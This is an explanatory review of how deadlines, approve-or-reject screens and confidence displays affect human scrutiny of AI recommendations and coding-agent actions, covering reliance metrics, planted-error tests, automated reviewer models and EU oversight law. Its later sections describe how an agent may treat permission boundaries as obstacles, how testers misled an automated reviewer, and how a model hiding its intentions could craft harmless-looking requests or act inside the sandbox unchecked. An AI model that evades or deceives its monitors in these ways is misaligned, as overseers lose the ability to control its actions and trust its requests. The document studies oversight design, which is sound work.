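# How deadlines, approve-or-reject choices and confidence displays affect human override of AI recommendations

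## What overriding an AI recommendation means and how scrutiny is measured

The EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, defines human oversight of AI as having at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. In practice, the person often intervenes through a single screen, where the system proposes something, such as a diagnosis or a command to run on a computer, and the person approves or overrides it. An override is any human decision that rejects, changes or stops what the system recommends or is about to do. People who design such screens worry about rubber-stamping, which means approving a recommendation without examining it enough to notice an error. Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses "quasi-automation" for systems that would otherwise run entirely by themselves and include a human only as a rubber stamp.

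### One approval screen

Cognition's Devin is an AI agent that carries out programming tasks through a series of actions. When a user gives it a task, Devin searches the user's code and presents a plan, often with snippets and links that the user can inspect. According to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, Devin then waits thirty seconds for feedback by default before going ahead. Clicking "Wait for my approval" removes the countdown.

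The features of this screen include the time allowed and the answers available. Devin's users can suggest changes to the plan or talk through alternatives. Anthropic describes a similar range for its own coding agent, Claude Code, where a user can approve an action once, refuse it, attach a note to either answer or, on some prompts, switch off further questions of the same kind. A simpler screen would have only approve and reject buttons. A designer could also add a confidence display, such as "92% sure" or a green mark beside the plan. This display helps only to the extent that it is well calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the system is right.

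These features need separate treatment because a company can change any one of them without changing the others. If an experiment shortens the deadline and removes the comment box at the same time, researchers cannot tell which change affected people's behavior.

### Levels of automation

A countdown settles what happens when the user does nothing. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, set out ten levels of automation, running from a human who does the whole job to a computer that does it all and need not even report back. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the list in 2000. At level 5 of their version, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a restricted time to veto, after which the computer acts. (The 1978 wording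 of level 6 was kinder to the human, who was to hear of the action in plenty of time to stop it.)

Devin's default is level 6, and the "Wait for my approval" button changes it to level 5. Specialists also call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. The two screens look almost identical, but if the user is away, the plan waits at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6. *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) makes the same distinction on a five-step scale for weapons. At one step, a program selects a target and a human must approve the attack. At the next step, which gives the human less control, the human has only a restricted time to veto it.

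The 2000 revision also applied the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Before the user sees an approval screen, Devin has already searched the code, picked out the relevant files and written the plan. So even at level 5, the user controls the last step but judges it largely on evidence the machine selected, unless they look for more.

### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

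An approval can be a mistake, and so can an override. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. As rates:

- Overreliance = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations
- Underreliance = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

On an agent's approval screen, the "recommendation" is the action the agent proposes, and a dangerous action counts as a wrong recommendation. Reviewers should be measured on both overreliance and underreliance, because someone who rejects everything has a perfect overreliance score of zero but an underreliance of 100%.

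Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists working with AI, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) distinguish two errors that automation bias can lead to. In a commission error, the person adopts wrong output without evaluating it critically. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it. Approval screens mostly invite commission errors, but a supervisor used to being asked for approval could also make an omission error by missing a harmful action that an agent takes without asking.

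Overreliance, automation bias and rubber-stamping are different things. Overreliance is measured by counting how often people accept bad recommendations, and automation bias is one possible explanation for that count. A reviewer who studies a bad recommendation for ten minutes and then accepts it has overrelied on the AI but has hardly rubber-stamped the recommendation. The reviewer may have missed the error because the task was too hard.

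### How far the advice moved the person

A wrong final answer that matches the AI's wrong answer does not show that the AI had any influence. The person might have got there alone. Psychologists who study advice deal with this by asking twice. In the judge-advisor method a person (the judge) gives an estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate. The usual score is the weight of advice:

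- Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Rosbach and colleagues asked pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Suppose an expert first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60%, and the expert's final answer is 50%. The expert has moved 10 of a possible 20 points, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, 1 means the expert fully adopted it, and a negative weight means the expert moved away from it. In earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues review, people typically gave advice a weight of only about 0.3, while general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI's help averaged about 0.54.

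The weight of advice is informative because it accounts for a person's first estimate. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) applied it to people predicting apartment prices with a model's help. Someone whose final prediction was close to the model's may have started far away and moved a lot, which gives a high weight of advice, or started close and barely moved, which gives a low one.

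The score is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. When the two are close, small movements produce large numbers. For example, someone who goes from 40 to 44 after advice of 42 gets a weight of 2. Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide how strong the effect was. The score also doesn't measure whether moving was a good idea. Moving only halfway toward the advice of an excellent system may be too little.

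The continuous scale also requires judges to estimate a quantity rather than choose among categories, as *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) points out. It therefore doesn't suit decisions to approve or reject a command, since a person can't partially approve one.

For choices of that sort, researchers keep the two steps and count how often people change their minds. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements with the system in which the person switched to agree with it. The paper also adopts two finer measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they began wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they began right and the AI was wrong.

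The result can change a good deal depending on which cases the denominator includes. If someone answers wrongly, sees the AI give the same wrong answer and sticks with it, the plain formula counts this as overreliance. The before-and-after measures exclude it because the AI changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used each approach and two used a third. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports "over-reliance" but counts only cases of initial disagreement, so its rates are not comparable with those from the plain formula. Rosbach and colleagues use a still stricter definition, counting automation bias only where wrong advice overturned an initially correct assessment, and found a rate of about 7% among their 28 experts.

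Another problem with asking twice is that requiring people to give their own answer before they see the AI's (a decide-first design) may itself make them think harder. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used two or more steps like this, and 20 used novices. Few approval screens require any input before showing the proposal. The most thoroughly measured situation therefore differs from the one most supervisors of AI agents face.

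### What an approval rate can show

Product logs record approvals and rejections, but rarely the answer a reviewer would have given before seeing the AI's recommendation. A very high approval rate does not necessarily mean that reviewers aren't checking the recommendations.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, and a reviewer approves 97%. The 30 rejected actions may include all 20 dangerous ones or none of them.

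| Dangerous actions among the 30 rejections | Overreliance | Underreliance | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 of 20 (0%) | 10 of 980 (1.0%) | 990 |
| 10 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 20 of 980 (2.0%) | 970 |
| 0 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 30 of 980 (3.1%) | 950 |

The reviewers in the top and bottom rows both approve 97% of actions, although the first is superb and the second is useless. Overall accuracy is not a much better guide to scrutiny. A person who approves all 1,000 actions unread makes 980 correct decisions, more than the reviewer in the middle row, who catches half of the dangerous actions.

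An approval rate higher than the share of safe actions shows that some dangerous actions were approved. At 99% approval there are only 10 rejections, so at least 10 of the 20 dangerous actions must have gone through. Reaching this conclusion requires knowing how many actions were dangerous. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows more generally that the same rate of following advice can lead to very different accuracy. In its example, a weaker AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow its advice 66.7% of the time. Their combined accuracy is 100% if they reject exactly the wrong advice, but 33.3% if they reject only good advice.

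Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. That may well be true, but the percentage doesn't prove it.

Trends in approval have the same weakness. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) treats rising approval of AI-written code as a sign of declining scrutiny, and reports a rise of 9.1 percentage points among people reviewing code from the agent Copilot. But approval would also rise if the code improved. Among reviewers who handled code from more than one agent, approval rose by roughly 9 to 10 points whichever agent had written the code. That fits a change in the reviewers better than a change in one agent's code, although the study had too few overlapping cases for a proper test.

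Some logged approvals and rejections come from timeouts rather than human decisions. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* explains that its coding agent Jules eventually approves its own plan, on a timer, if the user navigates away. In *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a reply says that requests to switch modes expire after 15 seconds, and that if the user is in another window, the agent receives a rejection even though the user clicked nothing. Anyone computing approval rates from such records has to exclude the timeouts first.

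### Planted errors and response times

Calculating overreliance requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. In ordinary use, people learn this late or never, and approved errors look the same as approved successes in the log. Errors may also be rare. At the 2% rate in the example above, a reviewer sees one dangerous action in every 50 on average, so an experimenter would wait a long time for enough of them. Researchers therefore plant recommendations they already know are wrong.

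Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, it replaced one permission prompt with the text of a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, so overreliance on the planted command was 86.4%. This is much better evidence of poor scrutiny than the 97%. The obviousness of the danger matters because even careful readers could have missed a subtle error. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own code and had little to lose, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the same testers refused, so their underreliance is unknown. Ordinary users refuse about 3% of prompts. If the two groups are at all alike, the higher refusal rate suggests that the testers could tell dangerous commands from routine ones to some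 small degree.

Workplaces could run the same kind of test on their own staff. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) discusses deliberately making the AI's advice better or worse than a person's own answer, which would in principle reveal both underreliance and overreliance.

Response time is easier to collect, since any log with timestamps will include it. It limits how much checking could have taken place, but doesn't show how much of that time went into checking. If someone approves a two-hundred-line script after one second, they can't have read it all. But an experienced developer can recognise a harmless command to list files almost instantly, and someone who took four minutes to approve a command may have been answering email.

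A better measure records whether the person looked at the evidence. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students steer a drifting cursor with a joystick while an automated aid announced "danger" or "safe" about a set of four photographs. The photographs were on a separate display, so to check the aid, a student had to stop steering and switch displays, which took half a second. This let Schuler and Yang measure "blind compliance", the share of alarms that a student acted on without looking at the photographs. It rose from 0.29 in the first 25 trials to 0.54 in the last 25. The nearest equivalent on an approval screen would be whether the user opened the code behind the plan.

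Checking less did not make these students worse at their job. Their threat-detection scores stayed about level while their steering scores rose from 156 to 202. The aid's alarms were right 70% of the time, so trusting it and focusing on steering was defensible. The students' checking habits still differed widely in the final quarter, when about 15 of the 41 followed more than 90% of alarms without checking and about as many did so for fewer than 10%.

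## Three views of quick human approval

The students who learned to act on alarms without looking at the photographs lost little by doing so. Researchers disagree about whether the same is true of a developer who approves an agent's command after one second. Some think the developer's attention has run out and a better screen could have helped. Others think the developer may have correctly judged that a closer look wasn't worth the time. A third group doubts that such approvals, fast or slow, protect anyone much, and looks for other safeguards.

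### Protecting the reviewer's attention

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people could supervise AI agents well, but that current agents make this difficult. Users want their task finished, but they also have to act as the safety check on the agent doing it. To approve a step properly, they would need to judge it as an expert, remember what the agent has already done, follow its plan and foresee side effects. The agent also produces text faster than they can read it.

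This view draws on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the theory to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They think people form a rule of thumb about the AI as a whole, such as "it's usually right about this sort of thing", and apply it to case after case, rather than reading and weighing each recommendation and its explanation, as designers had mostly assumed. An explanation can then make things worse, because people who haven't read it take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. Buçinca and colleagues don't regard such shortcuts as foolish, because good shortcuts are a large part of expertise, though experts' shortcuts sometimes fail too, even when the stakes are high.

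If this is right, telling people to be careful won't achieve much. Medicine has tried to reduce doctors' errors of judgement by teaching them about common biases in advance, and by using cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt them at the moment of decision with a checklist, a pause or a demand to rule out another diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that the interruptions improve diagnosis more than the teaching does. They tested three versions for AI advice: people had to make their own decision before seeing the recommendation, wait 30 seconds for it to appear, or click a button to see it. These designs reduced overreliance in their experiment, but participants gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most.

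Mitchell and colleagues also worry about the effects of months of use. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as machines do more, so they are least prepared for the rare emergencies that need them. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signs of user approval. If tired reviewers tend to approve confident plans that are easy to skim, training will favour such plans, and later reviewers will see even less that makes them stop and think. This loop is still a conjecture, and the paper doesn't show it happening in any particular product.

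Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose add steps to a review. A reviewer might have to record a view before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before a risky step. Other remedies reduce how much people have to review. A developer can fix in advance what the agent may do without asking, group related actions into one review, and let software check anything that needs no judgement. Mitchell and colleagues treat expert attention as scarce and want to focus it on fewer decisions, rather than have people approve everything more slowly.

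Employers can also schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people practise the work without AI, plant known errors to see who catches them, and drop output targets that penalise careful reading. Mitchell and colleagues admit that some of this is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse, and that a measure of good reviewing may become unreliable once people know they are judged by it.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent needs someone to authorise an action partway through a plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for users to settle into good habits. Their reply establishes that supervising an agent is harder than using a search engine, but it is less convincing on whether people will improve with practice. This is because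 the evidence on agents is still mostly early studies and self-reports, and much of the other evidence comes from other kinds of automation.

Another objection is that clearer explanations and fuller logs will solve the problem. The reply is that both help, but neither makes a reviewer less tired after an afternoon of approving requests.

### Quick approval as a sensible use of time

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is a choice rather than an inevitable product of how the mind works. As an example, they note that people rarely pick an automatically suggested reply when they write an important email to their boss. Someone who receives a recommendation can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer or just accept it. In the researchers' account, people weigh drawbacks such as time and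 effort against benefits such as accuracy, money or professional pride, often without noticing, and take the option that looks best.

This would explain why so many experiments found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance. In one earlier study, people answered questions about a passage of text, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage itself. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would help when the task is hard and the explanation is quick to check.

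They tested this with mazes. A simulated AI suggested the way out, and in some conditions it also highlighted its reasoning on the maze. The highlighting made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes but reduced it in hard ones, where following a marked path takes far less work than finding one. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance. In a final study, participants could give up part of their reward to get an explanation along with the AI's suggestion. They gave up more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read, as one would expect if they were weighing effort against money.

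A simple inequality applies the same reasoning to a reviewer who is deciding whether to check a recommendation before approving it. Checking pays when

p × d × L > cost of checking

where p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d is the chance that the check will find the error, and L is the loss if the error goes through.

Suppose that one recommendation in 20 is wrong, an error costs $100, and the reviewer's time costs $0.05 per second. A 40-second check that finds 60% of errors saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $100 = $3 on average and takes 40 × $0.05 = $2 of the reviewer's time, so it is worth doing. Now suppose the screen allows only 10 seconds, in which the reviewer would find just 5% of errors. The check then saves 0.05 × 0.05 × $100 = $0.25 on average and takes $0.50 of the reviewer's time, so the reviewer does better to approve at once.

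The reviewer is rubber-stamping because the deadline leaves no time for the only check worth making, not because they are lazy. Training them to be more vigilant would waste their time, but removing the deadline, or making errors visible within 10 seconds, would give them a reason to look.

The calculation leaves out the option of rejecting an action without reading it. Approving without a check has an expected loss of p × L, which is 5 here, so a reviewer who can't check should approve only actions worth at least 5 to them.

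Checking also becomes less worthwhile as the AI improves. If the error rate falls from one in 20 to one in 50, the 40-second check prevents an average loss of only 1.2 but still takes time worth 2, so a sensible reviewer stops checking. Errors that slipped past the check before the improvement caused an average loss of 2 per recommendation, and errors cause the same loss afterwards with no check. The reviewer saves 40 seconds each time, but someone looking only at the log would see a sharp drop in scrutiny.

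*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) sets out a related model, in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem alone. A rational person accepts when

P(AI right) > P(human right) − effort cost ÷ (value of a right answer over a wrong one)

If a right answer is worth 10 points more than a wrong one and the effort of solving the problem is equivalent to losing 1 point, the last term is 0.1. Someone who would be right 80% of the time alone will then accept the answer of an AI that is right only 75% of the time. They know they would do better alone, but the improvement is too small to justify the effort.

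Neither formula shows that quick approval benefits anyone but the reviewer. If a mistake harms the public by 100 but the reviewer by only 10, the reviewer gains 0.3 from the 40-second check, far less than the 2 they lose by doing it, so they will skip a check that everyone else would want. An employer could change this by paying bonuses for caught errors or by paying for review time separately from output.

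The reviewer also has to know roughly what p, d and L are. People who approve an agent's commands seldom learn p, and someone who underestimates it will skip checks that were worth making. The inequality then explains the behaviour but doesn't justify it. It can also be made to explain any failure to check, since one can always suppose some hidden effort or inconvenience. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the difficulty and the pay themselves. But their participants were online workers solving low-stakes mazes, which some found fun, with explanations the researchers had made perfect. The researchers say they don't know how far their findings extend to high-stakes work.

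Vasconcelos and colleagues also reinterpret cognitive forcing functions, suggesting that they work by making it less worthwhile to rely on the AI. A 30-second wait fits this account well, because someone who has to wait anyway saves no time by not thinking. Buçinca and colleagues would say that the wait breaks a habit. Both accounts predict less overreliance, so we can't tell which is right from the success of a forced pause. A better test is whether high stakes alone are enough to reduce overreliance. The effect of pay in the mazes suggests that motivation helps, but the mistakes of experienced doctors, who have strong reasons to get a diagnosis right, suggest that it has limits.

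### Looking for protection elsewhere

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, and the companies that sell coding agents have both concluded that case-by-case approval is a weak safeguard.

In government, judges, welfare officials and child-protection workers now receive algorithmic recommendations. These officials have to treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's circumstances. Requiring human oversight of an algorithm looks like a good compromise, because the algorithm is expected to make decisions consistent while the human can adapt them to each case. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that prescribe or recommend such oversight. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition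 in some cases, but only with "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions.

He finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. Second, and worse, requiring human review can make a bad algorithm acceptable. For example, a welfare agency might want to use an error-prone tool for detecting fraud. Without a human reviewer, the agency would have to defend the tool's accuracy. If it adds one, it can say that a person makes every decision, and if the tool wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who clicked "approve". In this example, having a reviewer does more harm than having none, because the agency might never have been allowed to adopt the tool without one.

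Reviewers often have little chance of doing better. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that the people who oversee automated decisions to ban Gmail accounts "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

Green would still let governments use algorithms with human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without democratic approval. A better approval screen could help an agency supply the evidence, but Green thinks governments shouldn't use algorithms that violate people's rights, no matter how they are supervised.

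The first flaw he identifies doesn't make reviewers useless, since someone who catches half of an algorithm's errors is unreliable but may still be well worth having. The second flaw is more serious, and laboratory studies of overreliance can't establish it, because it depends on whether agencies and legislators relax once they know that a human is involved. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that keeping a human in the loop is fast becoming the default safeguard for US government AI, which at least shows that policymakers still find the idea reassuring.

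The developers' argument starts from how users react to frequent approval requests. OpenAI's coding agent Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit files and run commands without reaching the network or the rest of the computer. In its default mode, it must ask the user before doing anything outside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that these interruptions harm security, because some frustrated users switch to a mode with no restrictions, others write standing permissions that are far too broad, and others approve commands they don't understand. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Anthropic similarly found that by June 2026 nearly half of the people who use Claude Code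 from the command line had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt.

An extra prompt can make users less safe if it annoys them into turning prompts off. Both companies now offer a mode in which a separate AI model reviews the requests. Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 actions by Codex, of which 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewing model approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way forward after four of the refusals, and only three questions reached a person. They think the reviewer should be separate because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat the boundary as an obstacle. A model also doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the automated check blocked far more of them than the human testers did.

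Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another advantage. Its reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use explanations to persuade the reviewer to approve something, as it could with a human reading a fluent plan.

The model's main weakness is working out what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. The user knows what they meant and could settle this in a moment, which is a good reason to keep asking people some questions, even if they are bad at spotting dangerous commands.

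Both companies acknowledge that automated review has limits. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves and concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every request. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the automated reviewer into approving commands. They add that a model that hides its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check.

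Green wants people outside the agency to decide whether a system belongs there before anyone uses it. The developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, instead give the decision to another of their own models, and they also earn money when their agents run longer without stopping. That financial interest is a reason to have outsiders test the reviewing models, though not to dismiss the developers' argument. The developers are closer to Mitchell and colleagues, who also recommend automatic checks and fewer questions. They disagree mainly about how much to leave to the person's judgment.

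### What Article 14 requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI, a category that includes systems for sifting job applications. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14* entry, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

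- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

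None of these duties applies yet. Under an amending regulation of July 2026, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that fall under EU product-safety law. Systems in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

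The article sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. Even if a screen with a 10-second countdown had a stop button and a warning about automation bias, regulators would still have to decide whether the oversight was effective. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar complaint about governance frameworks in general, which list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can.

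The loophole Green describes is narrower here than in many of the policies he examined. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk. A company therefore can't avoid the Act's other requirements by having a person approve each output.

### Where the views part

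When a hurried reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation, the cause may be the deadline or the poor advice. In the example above, the loss from errors is 5 per recommendation if nobody checks and 2 if the reviewer makes the 40-second check. A deadline that rules out the check adds 3 to the loss, while doubling the error rate but leaving time for the check adds 2. With other numbers, worse advice could easily add more than the deadline, so experiments need to vary the time and the quality of the advice separately. The cost-benefit account also implies that people will check more when they notice the advice getting worse. People who rely on a rule of thumb about the AI may be slow to notice.

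The views also differ on whether a choice between "approve" and "reject" is a problem. Mitchell and colleagues suggest offering several options at risky moments, so that the reviewer has to compare them. On the cost-benefit account, the response options matter if they change how much effort an override takes. If rejecting a plan means doing the whole job by hand, a reviewer may accept a flaw that they would have fixed with an "edit" button. Green's objection to unjustified algorithms would still apply if the official had more options.

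Confidence displays look most useful on the view that reviewers are managing their time. Suppose that 100 recommendations have an average error rate of 5%, but a well-calibrated display shows that 10 of them have a 41% chance of being wrong and the other 90 have a 1% chance. Checking all 100 for 40 seconds each gains 300 and costs 200, for a net gain of 100. Checking only the doubtful 10 gains 246 and costs 20, for a net gain of 226. With a badly calibrated display, more of the errors would be among the 90 that the reviewer skips. Buçinca and colleagues' findings about explanations suggest that people may also take the mere presence of a number as a sign that the system is competent.

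The widest disagreement is over whether better prompts can make human approval a real safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues think they can, provided employers also change working conditions. Vasconcelos and colleagues' results suggest that a prompt will help to the extent that it makes errors easier to find. The developers would reserve human review for a few high-stakes actions and for questions about what the user wants. Green would ask for evidence that a particular prompt works before any agency relied on it.

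## Do deadlines make people accept more AI errors?

Deadlines usually make people follow an AI's advice more often. It is harder to say whether they also make people accept more of its mistakes, because someone who defers more will accept more good recommendations as well as more bad ones, and many experiments report only the total number accepted.

The evidence on whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI is mixed. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of how heavily programmers rely on AI tools, and tests it by giving 20 people one hour for a web-programming task and another 20 people four hours. The paper's reasoning is that a valid measure should score the one-hour group higher, since there is "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance. But one of the studies cited for this claim found no significant rise in accepted errors, and another found that pressure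 could improve people's use of advice as well as worsen it. A 2023 experiment not cited there found that people with less time to consider the AI's suggestion agreed with it less.

### Kinds of deadline

Time limits in these studies ranged from hard cut-offs to timers that people could overrun. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, gave 36 military cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether a drone should attack, and the next trial began if they hadn't decided. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, but people could keep working after the clock reached zero, when it turned red and counted into negative numbers. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs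 Don't Make a Right*, gave pathology experts a ten-second countdown to estimate tumour cells. The tissue image blurred after three-quarters of that time, but the experts could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended.

Most of the experiments limit the time for each case, whereas workplaces more often set targets and quotas. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, mention passport-control targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. Rosbach and colleagues concede that pathologists feel pressure from the number of specimens waiting rather than from a countdown on each one. A reviewer with a quota can hurry through the easy cases and save time for a hard one, which a per-case timer doesn't allow. The experiments may therefore exaggerate the effect of a quota on hard cases, and they can't show its effect on a reviewer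 after hours of work.

A time limit can also apply to only one stage of a decision, either looking at the case or thinking about the AI's suggestion. These two limits have different effects, which explains much of the disagreement among the results.

### Less searching and smaller corrections

Time pressure could make people accept AI advice more often because they look at less of the evidence. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) directly measured how much people looked at. Its 45 novices searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, moving the mouse over each image to uncover it piece by piece. Some had 5 seconds per bag and others had 10. In half the trials, a red or green circle first showed whether an automated aid, which was right 85% of the time, had classified the bag as containing a weapon.

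People with 5 seconds uncovered less of the image, but only when the bag held no weapon. This fits a standard model of visual search in which people examine items one at a time and stop when they find the target, so they have to search the whole bag to be sure it holds no weapon. If the same holds for reviewing an AI's work, a deadline should interfere most with careful approvals, because a reviewer can reject a plan after finding one flaw but has to read all of it to know that it has none.

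The experiment may understate how much deadlines make people accept AI errors. The researchers dropped three people, all from the 5-second group, because in the second half they either gave no answers or answered without uncovering any of the image. Anyone who answered without seeing any of the image was either rubber-stamping the AI's recommendation or guessing.

Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, found a similar pattern when people looked for target letters in a simulated medical image. Participants searched less both under time pressure and when they had a highly reliable aid. Rieger and Manzey conclude that people were following the aid without checking it thoroughly.

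Time pressure may also keep people closer to the AI's answer through anchoring, the tendency for the first piece of information to pull later judgements toward it. In Swaroop and colleagues' account, people start from the AI's answer and adjust toward their own view, which takes effort, and hurried people stop sooner. Suppose an AI estimates that 60% of the cells in an image are tumour cells. A pathologist who would settle on 45% with plenty of time might only reach 52% in ten seconds.

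In the pathology data, experts relied modestly more on the AI under a countdown. Rosbach and colleagues found mean reliance of 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, on a scale where 0 means experts ignored the AI and 1 means they adopted its estimate. Rosbach and colleagues later modelled each final estimate in the same data as a weighted mixture of the expert's own earlier estimate and the AI's. Under the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. If the AI and the expert disagreed by 30 points, the extra weight would move the final answer only about 2 points closer to the AI.

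The reliance scale divides the distance the expert moved by that distance plus the remaining gap to the AI's estimate. It ignores the direction of the move, which could inflate its part of this result. An expert who first said 40%, saw the AI's 60% and then said 35% would score 5 ÷ (5 + 25) = 0.17, as if they had moved slightly towards the AI's estimate. The experts made their two sets of estimates at least two weeks apart, so some of the movement was probably inconsistency. If hurried estimates are more erratic, the scale will show more reliance. The weighted model doesn't share this flaw, and its result is in the same direction.

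The experts relied on the AI more under the countdown, but they abandoned a correct assessment for the AI's wrong one equally often, in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. These errors were larger under the countdown, missing the true percentage by an average of 28 points instead of 19, though Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference statistically because there were so few cases. A binary count of errors would not show the difference in size, and an approve-or-reject screen allows only a binary count.

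### The alien-medicine experiments

Swaroop and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether a timer raises overreliance. Participants recruited online played doctors treating a series of sick aliens. Each alien had its own list of symptoms and set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, sometimes through an intermediate symptom that the participant had to work out. Two medicines were usually defensible, but one accounted for more of the symptoms. The better medicine scored 1, the second-best 0.5 and anything else 0.

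The AI recommended the best medicine for 60% of aliens, the second-best for 20% and a wrong one for 20%, for an average score of 0.70. Swaroop and colleagues counted overreliance whenever a participant gave the same wrong or second-best answer as the AI. About half of the "errors" in their overreliance rate were therefore acceptable but second-best prescriptions. The researchers included them because people can easily confirm that such an answer works and stop looking for a better one.

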